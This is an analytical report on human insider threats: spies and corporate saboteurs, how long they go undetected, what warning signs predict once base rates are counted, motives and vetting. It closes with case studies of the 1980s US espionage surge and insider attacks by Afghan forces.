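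Stings can also end long spying careers, as with Rocha, who boasted about his work to an undercover agent he believed was Cuban. But investigators need some other reason to suspect a person before they set up a sting.

The share of spies caught on their first attempt, excluding those who defected, rose from 23 percent in 1945–1977 to 38 percent afterward. Taylor and Snow believe that better surveillance explains the increase. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up a secret court to authorize wiretaps in national security cases. Before then, evidence from such wiretaps often failed in court. Authorized surveillances also rose, from an average of 177 a year in 1965–1974 to 530 a year in 1980–1994.

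FISA probably helped, but the timing is weak evidence of how much. Many of those orders concerned foreign officials, and the Carter administration had also started prosecuting spies whom earlier governments would have dealt with quietly. Wood and Wiskoff could not tell whether counterintelligence had improved or the spies of the 1980s were less competent. Later data suggest that incompetence mattered a good deal. The FISA court approved about 1,000 orders in 2000, but in Herbig's data the share of spies intercepted before passing anything fell from 39 percent in the 1980s to 28 percent afterward.

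Tips from relatives, friends and colleagues can expose a spy at any stage. Walker's former wife knew about his spying for years before she reported it, and Manning confided in a near-stranger who reported Manning within days. These tips depend on the insider's personal life, so an employer has little control over when they come.

Routine checks sometimes expose insiders too. The CIA officer Jim Nicholson did badly on a routine polygraph in October 1995, 16 months after he began spying. The result led to an investigation and, 13 months after the test, his arrest. No routine check exposed any of the eight people in the table above, although most had been through several.

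Technical monitoring is best at finding a culprit once the government knows what was taken. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, printed a secret report on 9 May 2017 and mailed it to a news site, which showed a copy to the government. The NSA found from its records that six people had printed the report and that only Winner among them had emailed the site from a work computer. The FBI arrested her on 3 June, 25 days after she printed it. When Snowden copied documents, nobody was looking for a theft, and his copying resembled a system administrator's ordinary work.

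Defectors and purchased files often expose people whom every other method has missed, sometimes decades after they began spying. Mitrokhin's notes helped expose Robert Lipka, who began spying in 1965 and was arrested in 1996, and George Trofimoff, who began in 1969 and was arrested in 2000. A country that gains a good source inside a rival's intelligence service may therefore see its average time to detection rise even though its security has improved, because old cases come to light.

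### Sabotage and theft at companies

Employers usually discover sabotage quickly because something stops working. Muneeb Akhter allegedly began deleting databases within minutes of losing his job. But a saboteur can prepare earlier, and the preparation may go unnoticed. Davis Lu, a software developer at the manufacturer Eaton, planted code that was crashing servers by early August 2019, along with a "kill switch" that would lock out other users if the company disabled his account. The kill switch stayed hidden until 9 September, when Eaton put him on leave and the switch locked out thousands of employees. For sabotage, employers should therefore record both when the insider first tampered with a system and when the damage began.

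The time to detection varies more for data theft. Most of the 29 thefts for foreign beneficiaries that Collins and colleagues studied took place shortly before the insider resigned or took another job. In 26 cases, the insider planned the theft beforehand. Two insiders had one-way tickets to the beneficiary's country when airport searches uncovered their thefts. An employer therefore has a good chance of finding this kind of theft by checking a departing employee's recent downloads before their last day.

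It would miss someone who has no plans to leave. Over more than five years, a senior research engineer in the same study sold a manufacturer's trade secrets to a foreign company for over $150,000. He sent them by email and fax and had the payments go to relatives. The manufacturer found out only when it interviewed a former employee of the foreign company for a job. Linwei Ding's theft from Google went undetected for about 19 months. According to prosecutors, he copied text from confidential files into a notes program, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He began in May 2022, and Google found the uploads around the end of December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a startup.

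Recent averages come mainly from vendors. The Ponemon Institute's 2025 survey put the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days, down from 86 in 2023. Its sponsor, DTEX Systems, sells insider-risk software meant to shorten that time. As in Ponemon's other insider surveys, most of the incidents were negligence. Time to contain an incident also differs from time undetected. If the count starts when a company notices a problem, it leaves out the months or years before that. It also omits thefts that nobody notices. The 81-day figure may be useful for planning a response, but comparing it with the 2.8 years for spies would wrongly suggest that companies catch malicious insiders twelve times as fast.

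### Duration and damage

A longer career gives an insider more chances to do harm, but harm rarely builds up at a steady rate. Ames did some of his worst damage in June 1985, two months after he began, when he gave the KGB the names of nearly all the CIA's important Soviet sources. Taylor and Snow attribute the deaths of at least ten people to his reports. Catching him after one year instead of nine would have protected later operations, but it would have been too late for many of those people.

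The damage Walker did depended much more on time. According to The Moscow Times' *A New Style of Turncoat*, the key cards he sold let the Soviets decrypt much of the Navy's most highly classified traffic. The keys changed regularly, so the Soviets needed a steady supply, and each year that he and his recruits went undetected exposed another year of messages.

The volume of material is an equally poor guide to harm. Hanssen gave Moscow about 6,000 pages over 21 years, while Manning released more than 700,000 documents in six months. But Hanssen's pages identified Russians who were secretly working for the United States, some of whom were executed. John Yai stayed in contact with North Korean intelligence for about five years and sent it only publicly available information.

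An organization can estimate damage better by asking what an insider could take or destroy in the first day, month and year. If a system administrator can copy the most valuable files in one night, cutting the average time to detection from three years to three months will do little to protect those files.

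## Judging what warning signs predict

Most known spies and saboteurs showed some sign of trouble beforehand, such as debt, a grievance or quarrels at work. But these signs are poor predictors, because the loyal employees who show them far outnumber the spies and saboteurs. A test that caught 80 percent of active spies and wrongly flagged 16 percent of everyone else would flag about 180,000 loyal Americans with clearances for each spy. Warning signs are more useful for deciding whom to help, whom to give a low-effort check, and whom to look at first when something goes missing.

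### Signs that appear in the cases

PERSEREC's researchers looked for personal problems among the 209 Americans in their espionage database. Herbig reports how many had each problem, mostly in the six months before they began spying. A person can appear in several rows.

| Sign | People | Share of 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
| Unexplained affluence while spying | 44 | 21% |
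| Greed or a strong wish for money | 36 | 17% |
| Radically changed behavior, before or during spying | 29 | 14% |
| Financial irresponsibility | 22 | 11% |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| New extramarital affair | 20 | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| New engagement or marriage | 11 | 5% |
| Death of a relative or close friend | 7 | 3% |

These shares are minimums, because published accounts often lacked the information the researchers wanted. A reporter is also more likely to mention a spy's debts than the death of a friend, so the order of the rows may partly reflect what reporters consider newsworthy.

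Some warning signs appear only after the spying has begun. Unexplained affluence appears only if the spy is paid, and 68 percent of spies who began since 1990 received nothing. Drinking can also result from spying. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, cite a 2010 study of 24 convicted American spies, which found that 20 had difficulties with alcohol and nine drank more once they were spying.

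The evidence on sabotage is more detailed. For each of their 49 incidents, Keeney and colleagues started from the damage and worked backward to when the insider first had the idea. They read investigative and court files, interviewed people at 25 companies and 39 police or prosecuting agencies, and answered several hundred questions about each case. They managed to interview only one of the saboteurs.

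In 92 percent of the cases, an event or series of events prompted the insider to act, most often dismissal (47 percent), a dispute with an employer (20 percent) or a demotion or transfer (13 percent). Before the attack, 80 percent of the insiders had worried someone by, for example, arriving late, missing work, arguing with coworkers or doing their jobs badly. Almost all of these had worried people at work. Of the insiders, 62 percent planned the attack in advance, and in 37 percent of cases the planning was noticeable.

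When they attacked, 43 percent of the insiders still had authorized access. Employers had already revoked access for 31 percent, who got in anyway, often through a colleague's account or one they had secretly created. The remaining 26 percent had left, but nobody had disabled their access, which an employer can do without predicting who is dangerous.

These percentages are rough. With only 49 cases, the true value behind the 80 percent figure could be anywhere from about 66 to 89 percent because of chance alone. Keeney and colleagues also left a case out of a percentage when its file didn't answer the relevant question. Nine in ten of the insiders faced criminal charges, so cases that employers settled quietly are probably underrepresented.

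### From personal trouble to betrayal

Saboteurs and spies seem to have a good deal in common. Band, Cappelli and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage*, studied 30 saboteurs and nine spies. They drew a diagram of causes and effects for each crime and then combined the two. They found six things that the crimes shared:

1. Most of the insiders had personal predispositions, such as a mental health disorder, poor social skills or a history of breaking rules.
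2. Stressful events, including punishment at work, usually made the crime more likely.
3. Other people could often see worrying behavior before and during the crime.
4. Many insiders did things on computers that could have alerted the organization.
5. Organizations often ignored broken rules or failed to notice them.
6. Weak controls on access to buildings and computers made the crime easier.

The details differed more than this list suggests.

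| | Saboteurs | Spies |
|---|---|---|
| Personal need | Often revenge after a conflict with a supervisor | Often money, sometimes with a grievance |
| Influence of outsiders | Rare | Foreign handlers encouraged some to continue |
| Means of access | Often hidden routes that a system administrator had set up | Usually their own accounts, to get files they didn't need for their jobs |
| Discovery | Usually after systems failed | Usually after a suspicion led to closer monitoring |

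Band and colleagues concluded that sabotage and espionage are variations on the same behavior. Nine spies are weak evidence for that, especially because PERSEREC had picked cases in which the spy used computers, which made them more like the saboteurs. The team had also built much of its sabotage model before it studied espionage, and it had to infer some causes that the files did not record.

Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist on that team, had arranged similar elements into a sequence in earlier research for PERSEREC. In the critical path that Shaw and Sellers describe, a person with some predisposition comes under stress and begins to behave in worrying ways, and the organization then responds badly. CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* adds "crime scripts" to the path, which are the steps that accompany the act itself.

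One saboteur studied by Band and colleagues fits the path well. She was a database administrator at a US government agency and had a good record until doctors diagnosed her with a depressive disorder. Her male coworkers began overriding her technical decisions. Her work got worse and the conflicts grew. The human resources department did not act on her complaint, and her supervisor demoted her. She found another job, but when she learned that she had lost a discrimination case against the agency, she logged in remotely and deleted critical data. Restoring the data took 115 employees 1,800 hours.

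Other cases fit less well. One saboteur, who had no grievance, deleted the database that gave emergency services the addresses of 911 callers. He wanted to impress a new supervisor by rescuing the system after it failed. Michael Peri, an Army signals specialist, fled to East Germany with a laptop and military secrets the day before he was due to give a presentation for a "Soldier of the Month" award. He felt overworked and was terrified of public speaking, but his colleagues and superiors did not know how frightened he was.

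The fourth step of the path, a poor response by the organization, is particularly hard to test. Shaw and Sellers criticize employers for doing too little about Chelsea Manning and about Aaron Alexis, who shot 12 people dead at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. But they also describe a chief information officer who hacked his former company years after it dismissed him. He blamed the abrupt and humiliating way security staff had treated him. If both mild and harsh responses can be judged poor after an attack, nearly every attack will seem to follow a poor response.

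They also overstate the danger of dismissing people, writing that dismissed employees committed more than 80 percent of sabotage against critical infrastructure systems. In Keeney and colleagues' data, 59 percent of the saboteurs were former employees or contractors, and the employer had fired or laid off 55 percent of those:

0.59 × 0.55 = 32 percent of all the saboteurs

Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that very few employees go through all four steps, and that timely help can turn back even those who do. The path is therefore a reasonable description of the way many betrayals develop, but it does not show how likely a troubled employee is to betray anyone.

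### How common the signs are among loyal people

To work out that probability, an analyst needs a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a sign is among betrayers than among loyal people:

likelihood ratio = share of betrayers with the sign ÷ share of loyal people with the sign

The false positive rate is the share of loyal people who have the sign. However many spies have a sign, if its likelihood ratio is 1, it doesn't help identify them, because it is equally common among loyal people.

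A third of the spies in PERSEREC's data had trouble with debt, but in 2013 about 35 percent of American adults with a credit file had a debt in collections. If loyal clearance holders resembled the general public, the likelihood ratio would be about 1, and debt would barely help distinguish spies from them. Loyal holders probably have fewer bad debts than the public, because investigators check applicants' finances. If 10 percent of them had similar trouble, the ratio would be 3.3. PERSEREC's definition of debt trouble also differs from having a debt in collections, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

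Arrest records raise the same problem. Keeney and colleagues found that 30 percent of the saboteurs they studied had been arrested before, and 96 percent were men. By some estimates, around four in ten American men have been arrested by age 23. The rate may be lower for men in technical jobs, but the study doesn't show that saboteurs were more likely than their coworkers to have been arrested.

Like CERT's collection, most research on warning signs includes only people who committed the crime. In *Unauthorized Disclosure*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Sims (2015) reviewed 11 people who had disclosed secrets, including Ames, Hanssen and Snowden, and judged that ten of them were disgruntled. Her category also covered ideology and disillusionment. The likelihood ratio is about 5.5 if one loyal employee in six is disgruntled in this broad sense, but only 1.8 if half are,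 and either is possible.

Hindsight probably also makes the signs look stronger. After an arrest, investigators examine a spy's marriage, bank records and old quarrels, but nobody examines those of loyal colleagues. Witnesses may remember an awkward remark as sinister once they know what happened. The researchers who code the cases also know the outcome, which may affect how they code the signs.

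A second study of the sabotage cases suggests that the recorded share of insiders who showed warning signs depends heavily on how thorough the case files are. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, used 30 cases that had enough information for detailed analysis. In these, 97 percent of the insiders had drawn concern beforehand, compared with 80 percent in the full set of 49. If all 30 came from the 49 and both studies used the same standard, 29 of the 30 well-documented insiders had drawn concern, but only about 10 of the other 19 had.

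The thinner files may omit warning signs that were there, in which case 80 percent is too low, or a thorough enough search may find something worrying about almost anyone. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations only by searching the records of ordinary employees just as thoroughly. Moore and colleagues warn that findings from case comparisons like theirs can't be generalized with any confidence.

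Long lists of signs make the problem worse. Suppose a checklist has 20 signs, each of which applies to one loyal employee in ten, independently of the others. The share of loyal employees with at least one sign is then

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 percent

All nine spies in Band and colleagues' study had at least one of the predispositions on its list, as did every saboteur for whom there was enough information. This tells us very little, because the list is so broad that it includes addiction, poor hygiene and a record of misusing expenses.

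Band and colleagues knew they lacked a comparison group. They recommended applying a checklist to the personnel records of a general workforce, including people who had never caused concern, and warned that screening for predispositions would probably produce many false positives. They also cited research showing that employees quite often feel wronged by a supervisor and want revenge, but that fear of the consequences holds most of them back. Published studies comparing known spies with ordinary cleared colleagues are still hard to find, and without them any likelihood ratio for debt, divorce or disgruntlement is a guess.

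### Testing everyone for a rare act

Even a sign with a known and fairly high likelihood ratio performs badly when betrayal is rare. For example, the US National Research Council's 2003 review of the polygraph imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies, with a threshold set to catch 80 percent of the spies.

| | Spies | Loyal employees |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 8 | 1,598 |
| Pass the test | 2 | 8,392 |

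The test catches eight spies but also flags about 1,600 innocent people, so only one in 201 of those who fail is a spy. The example assumes a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90 percent of the time. That probably overstates the polygraph's accuracy in screening employees.

One spy per thousand employees is also far more than the American record suggests. A more realistic case is five active spies among 4.5 million cleared people. With the same test,

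5 × 0.80 = 4 spies flagged

4,499,995 × 0.16 = about 720,000 loyal people flagged

About one flagged person in 180,000 would be a spy. If there were 70 active spies because much spying goes undetected, the test would flag 56 of them, but only about one flagged person in 13,000 would be a spy.

It is quicker to do the calculation with odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

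The test's likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.16 = 5. Before the test, the odds that a given person is one of the five spies are 1 to 900,000, and failing the test raises them to 1 to 180,000. The test would need a likelihood ratio of 900,000 for a flagged person to be as likely as not to be a spy.

Combining several signs helps less than it might seem, because signs such as debt, divorce and heavy drinking often occur together. Once someone has two of these, the third adds little evidence. Nine signs with a likelihood ratio of 5 each would be enough if they were independent, because together they would multiply the odds by 5⁹, or almost two million, but very few spies would have all nine signs.

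A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more spies. In the council's alternative example, the test flags 39 loyal employees, but eight of the ten spies pass. Among 4.5 million people, the same threshold would flag one of the five spies and about 17,600 loyal people. The council concluded that polygraph tests were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees.

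A warning sign is more predictive at a company, but still not convincing on its own. Suppose an employer has 5,000 staff and the rate estimated earlier, 15 to 50 deliberate incidents per million employee-years. Suppose also that 80 percent of culprits behave in a worrying way beforehand, as the saboteurs did, and that 10 percent of loyal employees do too. The company would have about 500 worrying employees at any time, and could expect one of them to commit a deliberate incident every 5 to 17 years.

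Software that looks for insiders has the same difficulty, and a single accuracy score can hide it. On *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark made of synthetic company records, the language models DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had an F1 score of 0.80 for their final verdicts. F1 combines the share of culprits a detector finds with the share of its accusations that are right. But DeepSeek had a baseline false positive rate of 2.1 percent and escalated three people for review, while Llama had a rate of 81.3 percent and escalated 41. In a company of 5,000 people, these rates would mean about 105 and 4,065 false alarms.

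### Why colleagues seldom report

Coworkers often see signs that no database contains. In 31 percent of Keeney and colleagues' sabotage cases, someone else knew about the insider's plans, intentions or activities. In about two-thirds of those, or roughly one in five of all cases, it was a coworker. American regulations require people with clearances to report security concerns about each other, but according to Herbig they rarely do.

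Loyalty to colleagues is one reason employees may not report warning signs. In a 1994 national poll sponsored by PERSEREC, respondents split evenly on whether someone who sees a coworker break security rules should report it at once or first urge the coworker to stop. Shaw and Sellers add that employees may fear ruining a career or suffering retaliation, or may think management favors the person in question.

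Doubts about relevance also discourage reporting. In PERSEREC focus groups in the early 2000s, employees and supervisors said they would overcome their reluctance to report if the behavior was serious and clearly related to security. They could see why they should report a colleague who met a suspected foreign intelligence officer or kept classified papers at home, but found it harder to see how drinking, absence or marital trouble related to security. PERSEREC responded in 2005 with a shorter list of the most serious behaviors.

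Given the base rates, these employees probably had a point, since someone who decides that a colleague's divorce has nothing to do with espionage will almost always be right. Asking people to report every divorce and debt would overwhelm the security office with reports about loyal staff and might make employees take the whole list less seriously. Keeping classified papers at home should have a much higher likelihood ratio, because few loyal employees have a reason to do it. But a shorter list may increase reporting less than the focus group answers suggest, because it is easier to say you would report a friend than to do it.

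### Where the signs are still useful

A weak predictor can be a good reason to offer help. An employee with a drinking problem or unmanageable debts may need treatment or financial advice whether or not they would ever betray anyone. Flagging a loyal employee does little harm, and may do some good, if the employer responds with help. This works only if employees believe they will be helped, because someone who expects to lose their clearance after admitting to debts has a strong reason to hide them.

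Signs can also trigger checks that are quick and discreet. A 40-hour investigation of each of the 720,000 people in the clearance example would occupy about 14,400 investigators for a year. A ten-minute review of each person's records would occupy about 60. Suppose this review is followed by a more careful one of the people it flags, and each catches 80 percent of the spies it examines and wrongly flags 1 percent of the loyal people.

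| Stage | Spies still flagged | Loyal people still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 4 | 720,000 |
| Quick review | 3.2 | 7,200 |
| Careful review | 2.6 | 72 |

After the last check, about one flagged person in 29 is a spy, which would justify fully investigating everyone still flagged. But the checks have missed about half of the five spies. The calculation also relies on each check making different mistakes from the one before, which is optimistic because whatever makes a loyal person look suspicious in one check may do so in the next.

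Computer activity may be a better basis for such checks than personal problems. Leandro Aragoncillo, who passed secrets to politicians in the Philippines, searched an FBI system for material on that country for at least seven months, although his job gave him no reason to. He printed or downloaded 101 classified documents. The system logged his searches, but nobody reviewed the logs during that time. According to Moore and colleagues, 87 percent of the saboteurs they studied took technical steps beforehand that their employers missed, such as downloading hacking tools or creating hidden accounts.

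Some of these actions are hard to explain innocently, such as planting code to delete a company's files. Others are ambiguous, since analysts often have good reasons to look at files outside their usual subject. Band and colleagues called for research on how often ordinary users do the same things as malicious insiders. An organization can measure this more easily than marital trouble, because it already has logs of what its loyal employees do.

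Warning signs are most informative once investigators have narrowed the field. Six people printed the report that Reality Winner leaked. If each is treated as an equally likely suspect, the odds against any one of them are 5 to 1, and a sign with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises that person's probability of guilt to 50 percent. In the whole cleared population, the same sign raises it only to one in 180,000. The six-person calculation assumes that one of the six is guilty. When the list of suspects omits the guilty person, as it did for years in the search for Hanssen, even signs that look strong can implicate someone innocent.

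How an organization responds to a warning sign can create further risk. Band and colleagues found that punishment sometimes deepened a grievance, while ignoring broken rules could encourage an insider to go further. A manager who treats a worrying employee as a suspected traitor will nearly always be accusing a loyal person, and may give them a new grievance.

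## Finding what makes betrayal more or less common

The rate of insider betrayal depends heavily on conditions. Known spying by cleared Americans was more than three times as common in the 1980s as in the following decades. Afghan soldiers and police attacked their foreign allies almost nine times as often in 2012 as in 2010. The evidence is strongest for two conditions, access to something valuable and a known buyer for it. Vetting and punishment may matter just as much, but betrayal is so rare that their effect is very hard to measure.

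According to Herbig, every act of espionage has five basic elements: opportunity, conception (getting the idea), motive, weak internal restraint and weak external restraint. Opportunity and motive are much easier to test against data than the other three.

### Access and the idea

People with Top Secret clearances became known spies about five times as often as people with lower ones, which suggests that access matters. Access may also explain part of the gap between men and women. The PERSEREC database lists 191 men and 18 women, a ratio of nearly 11 to 1, but Herbig cites a 2012 estimate that four times as many men as women held government and military jobs with access to secrets. By that estimate, men with access were about 2.7 times as likely as women with access to become known spies.

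People without a clearance can spy through an accomplice who has access to classified material. Of the 62 offenders who had no clearance when they began, 21 had such an accomplice. Gwendolyn Myers worked in a bookstore and a bank while spying for Cuba with her husband, Kendall, a State Department analyst. He memorized documents or brought home notes, and she transcribed them.

Access alone is still a very weak predictor of betrayal. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than 10 in every million people with access to classified information (0.001 percent) ever commit treason, which is close to the known rate over a thirty-year career.

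The idea of spying usually comes from the insider. Among Americans who began spying since 1990, 39 of 66 (59 percent) volunteered. Friends or relatives recruited 11 of the others, and foreign intelligence services recruited 16, about a quarter of the total. In CERT's collection of mostly corporate crimes, SEI found that outsiders had recruited or induced only 14 percent of malicious insiders. But volunteers are easier to catch, so foreign services probably recruited a larger share of the spies who have not been caught.

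### What motives can explain

Money made up 41 percent of the motives Herbig counted for the first group of American spies, 45 percent for the second and 28 percent for the third. Her summary presents these figures as shares of spies, but many spies had more than one motive, so the share who had money as a motive is much higher.

| Motive, alone or with others | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
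|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Disgruntlement | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Ingratiation (wanting to please someone) | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| Recognition or ego | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| Thrills | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| Coercion | 10% | 3% | 3% |

Money therefore played a part in more than half of recent cases. Its share of all motives fell partly because the average number of motives per person rose from 1.5 in the first group to 2.0 in the last. Similarly, the published figure of 22 percent for divided loyalties (putting another country or cause before the United States) is a share of all motives, and corresponds to 30 of the 67 most recent offenders.

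A motive can account for a larger share of cases even as it becomes less common. In the 1980s, 18 people with divided loyalties began spying, or 1.8 a year. From 1990 to 2015, 30 did, or about 1.2 a year. Their share nearly doubled because spying for money fell much faster, from 5.8 people a year to 1.4.

Only about 15 percent of the defendants in the West German trials of the 1990s had begun spying for purely material reasons, which is not much different from the share among recent American spies. Money was the only motive for 29 percent of the first American group, 35 percent of the second and 10 percent of the third, which is the most recent. The German defendants also had a reason to claim high ideals, because German courts consider motive in sentencing.

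The Stasi preferred agents who believed in its cause. According to Herbstritt, its draft recruitment rules of 1959 warned that an agent who worked for money might switch to a higher bidder, and that a blackmailed agent had no reason to be loyal. Many defendants later said that the Stasi had pressured them, but Herbstritt found real coercion in only four of about 500 cases. Among informers who lived in East Germany, between a quarter and a half experienced pressure or coercion. The Stasi could coerce people far more easily when they could not leave the country.

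Coercion is also rare in recent American cases. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) found no case after 1980 in which coercion was the only or main motive. An employer that focuses on employees with embarrassing secrets would therefore miss nearly all the spies in these records.

### What holds people back

Internal restraint is hard to observe, but the Stasi's experience suggests that it can persist after someone has agreed to spy. Herbstritt describes a 1972 dissertation by Klaus Rösler, a colonel in Stasi foreign intelligence. Rösler wrote that new agents very often doubted their decision and their handlers frequently had to recruit them again. Regular payments and personal meetings helped keep agents dependent. Political conviction usually faded over the years.

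Researchers have also asked ordinary people what they would do. *Personality and situational predictors of insider threat* (2026) gave participants short fictional situations and measured their intention to attack an organization, which averaged 1.70 on a scale from 1 to 5. Such a study can compare situations or personalities, but it can't give a base rate, because almost everyone who admits to some temptation will never act on it.

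External restraint includes the risk of being caught and what happens afterward. Punishment became more certain over time, with 22 percent of offenders avoiding prison in the first group, 8 percent in the 1980s group and 4 percent in the latest. The share who received no payment rose from 35 to 60 and then to 68 percent. More people tried spying in the 1980s than before, even though offenders were more likely to go to prison and less likely to be paid. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because few of them can have known the odds, and even more might have tried if the penalties had been lighter.

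Colleagues who report suspicious approaches are another external restraint. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, sent employees three messages based on real approaches by foreign adversaries, each more direct than the last. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* puts the reporting rate at no more than 39 percent. At that rate, a recruiter would have a 61 percent chance of going unreported after contacting one employee, but only about an 8 percent chance after contacting five, if each decided independently whether to report. Even a modest reporting rate can therefore make it risky for a foreign service to approach many people in the same organization.

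### How much vetting can do

Entry screening can stop people who apply for a job in order to do harm, but they seem to be a small minority of insiders. *Reducing Insider Risk*, by CPNI, the predecessor of Britain's NPSA, notes that some insiders join with that aim while others turn during their employment. CPNI reported in 2013 on more than 100 British cases. About 6 percent involved deliberate infiltration, while about three-quarters of the insiders had acted on their own initiative after joining. *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment*, by the country's security service, NZSIS, similarly describes deliberate insiders who developed a grievance or found that the job did not meet their expectations.

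Of the 67 American spies who began since 1990, 34 were at least 40 years old when they started, and only 11 were under 30. Many must have passed their first background check long before they did anything wrong.

If 6 percent of insider cases involve infiltrators, a perfect test for harmful intent at entry would prevent only those 6 percent. Entry screening can still be valuable, because the 6 percent includes only infiltrators who got through, and nobody knows how many others the existing checks rejected or discouraged from applying. Screening may also exclude people who mean no harm at first but would be more likely to betray the organization later.

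Infiltrators may also last longer than other insiders. A Cuban intelligence officer recruited Kendall Myers and told him to look for work somewhere with access to secrets, such as the CIA or the State Department. He and his wife spied for about 30 years. Ana Montes, whom Cuba had also recruited before she got her access, lasted about 17. If infiltrators last three times as long as other insiders on average, 6 percent of new cases would make up a larger share of those active at any moment:

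(6 × 3) ÷ (6 × 3 + 94 × 1) = 16 percent

This is still a minority, so most of the risk comes from people who change after they are hired. Wood and Wiskoff reached that conclusion in 1992 and criticized the American system for putting most of its effort into initial screening. They cited research that rated the military's checks on existing clearance holders as moderately effective, but the rating was based on how the programs worked and did not show that they had reduced espionage.

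Continuous vetting is meant to fill this gap, but good evidence that it lowers the rate of betrayal is hard to find. The known American rate has changed too little since 2015 to show an effect, and waiting longer would not help much. At the old rate of 1.4 cases a year, there would be about 14 cases in ten years. If continuous vetting halved the true rate, the expected number would be 7, but there would be a 40 percent chance of seeing more than 7. If it had no effect, there would be a 3 percent chance of seeing 7 or fewer.

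Better detection makes it even harder to test whether a program prevents spying. Suppose continuous vetting halves the number of people who start spying but doubles the share who get caught. The number of known spies would stay the same, so the program would appear to have no effect. An agency could learn more by studying events that happen more often, such as unauthorized downloads, especially if it introduced new checks in some offices before others.

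### The American surge of the 1980s

In the 1992 data, 24 Americans began spying in the 1970s and 48 in the 1980s. Much of the increase came from the armed forces, where the number rose from 9 to 28. The military was slightly smaller in the 1980s, with about 2.1 million active members compared with an average of roughly 2.3 million in the 1970s, so the rate of new spies rose from about 0.4 to 1.3 per million service members a year.

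Most of these new spies were young and junior. In Herbig's later data, 28 of the 35 uniformed offenders of the 1980s came from the six lowest enlisted ranks. The share of all spies known to have misused drugs rose from 15 percent in the earlier group to 41 percent. The number of volunteers rose from about one a year to nearly five.

The surge may partly reflect the Carter administration's more aggressive prosecution of spies from 1977 onward. Herbig's 2008 report warns that the number of known active spies, which peaked in 1985, may be a better measure of prosecutions than of espionage. But a policy that began in 1977 can't easily explain why the number of service members who began spying fell from 3.5 a year in the 1980s to 0.6 a year after 1990. The military also shrank, but by far less.

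Better counterintelligence could also have made spying appear to surge, by catching amateurs who would once have given up unnoticed, but successful spying probably grew as well. Counterintelligence looked like a strong explanation in 1992, when Wood and Wiskoff knew of 62 people who had begun before 1980 and managed to pass information (1.8 a year) and 20 who had done so in the 1980s (about 2 a year). Nearly all the growth therefore consisted of people whom the authorities had stopped at the first attempt. By 2015, the number of known successful spies from the 1980s had risen to 45, or 4.5 a year. PERSEREC's wider criteria account for some of that increase.

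The end of the surge is easier to explain. Herbig counts each recipient to whom an American passed or tried to pass information. The rates below are her totals divided by the number of years in each period.

| Began spying | Soviet Union, Russia or Eastern bloc, per year | All other recipients, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 1980–1989 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1990–2015 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

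Spying for the Soviet bloc fell by more than 90 percent after 1990, while spying for everyone else hardly changed. The Soviet collapse removed an obvious customer, with an embassy that any would-be spy could find. The steady figure in the last column depends partly on leaks and export violations that prosecutors pursued more often in later years, so true spying for other recipients may have declined somewhat, but the contrast is too large to be explained by this alone.

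The loss of the Soviet buyer doesn't explain why the surge began, since Soviet intelligence had been buying American secrets for decades. More young service members may have needed money, or heard about spies and decided to copy them. The available data can't separate these explanations. An analyst using the 1980s rate today should at least ask whether a buyer is still as easy to find as the Soviet embassy was.

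### Attacks by Afghan forces

Afghan soldiers and police began killing the coalition troops who trained and fought alongside them, often enough to threaten the partnership. The table uses attack counts from the *Long War Journal*, a news site that tracked the attacks, and approximate average force sizes.

| Year | Attacks | Afghan forces | Coalition troops | Attacks per million Afghan personnel |
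|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5 | 230,000 | 115,000 | 22 |
| 2011 | 16 | 290,000 | 130,000 | 55 |
| 2012 | 44 | 330,000 | 115,000 | 133 |
| 2013 | 13 | 340,000 | 90,000 | 38 |
| 2014 | 4 | 340,000 | 45,000 | 12 |

The counts are minimums, because the coalition did not always announce attacks that killed no one. Even as a minimum, the 2012 rate was about 390 times the rate of known espionage among cleared Americans. The attacks caused roughly 15 percent of coalition deaths that year.

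Growth in the Afghan forces explains little of the increase in attacks. They nearly tripled between 2011 and 2012, while the Afghan forces grew by only about 14 percent and there were fewer coalition troops to attack. The Afghan forces expanded fastest in 2010, before the worst attacks, though rapid hiring then could have let in more dangerous recruits who attacked later.

Taliban infiltration is a second explanation. In August 2012 the coalition's commander, General John Allen, attributed about a quarter of the attacks to infiltrators and to Afghans whom the Taliban had pressured or influenced. A quarter of the 44 attacks is 11, which would not account for the 28 additional attacks even if the Taliban had been involved in none of the previous year's. But the estimate is uncertain, because many attackers died or escaped before anyone could question them.

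Other attackers seem to have acted on personal grievances or anger at foreign troops. In February 2012 American personnel burned copies of the Quran at Bagram air base, and several attacks followed within days. In March an American soldier murdered 16 Afghan civilians. But attacks peaked in August, so these events can't have been the only cause. News of earlier attacks may have given other angry men the idea, and the Taliban publicly encouraged more.

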